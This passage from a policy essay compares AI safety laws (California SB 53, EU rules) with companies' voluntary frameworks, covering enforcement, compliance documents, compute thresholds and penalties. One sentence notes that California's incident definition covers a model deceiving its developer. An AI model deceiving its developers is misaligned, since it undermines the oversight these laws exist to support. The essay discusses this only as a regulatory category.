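The duty to follow a published framework may turn out to be more important. Before 2026, a company that broke its own policy risked embarrassment, but now the state can sue it, so the Midas Project could frame its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex as an alleged breach of the law. The false-statement rule matters for a similar reason. A company must now be able to defend a statement such as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" to an attorney general as well as to critics, although the law protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

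A company can reduce this legal risk by promising less. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the same reason. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who has criticised several AI companies, objects that Anthropic's document is weaker than the RSP and contains no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply in which Dario Amodei disputed much of Calvin's wider criticism. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility.

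SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. But the description can be general, and the state can enforce only what the developer has written. If Calvin is right about the document, Anthropic has formally met the requirement while keeping its more demanding commitments in a policy it can change with little legal risk. Amodei's point also has some merit, because a company that can be fined for every broken promise has a reason to make fewer promises. The public may learn less from a cautious legal document than from an ambitious voluntary one.

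The three state laws require developers to write down their rules, follow them and report on the results, but none sets a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. The EU comes closer to doing so, because a signatory must judge the risk acceptable before proceeding and the AI Office can challenge its reasoning. The company still makes the first judgement and sets its own criteria.

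In some respects the voluntary reports go further than the disclosure laws. Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters against biological weapons had failed to cover contractors' chats for eleven months. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows greater danger. Nobody appears to have misused the model during Anthropic's lapse, so it would probably not qualify. The public learned about it because the RSP requires Anthropic to report notable lapses.

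The state laws also define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, which in California must exceed 10^26 operations. A company that used better methods to reach the same capabilities with less computation could fall outside these laws, but a capability threshold in a safety framework would still apply.

The penalties differ enough to affect how seriously companies take each law. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that counts as large in California, the state's limit of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of that revenue. The EU could fine a company of about that size €15 million, and the amount grows with revenue, while California's limit stays the same however large the company is.
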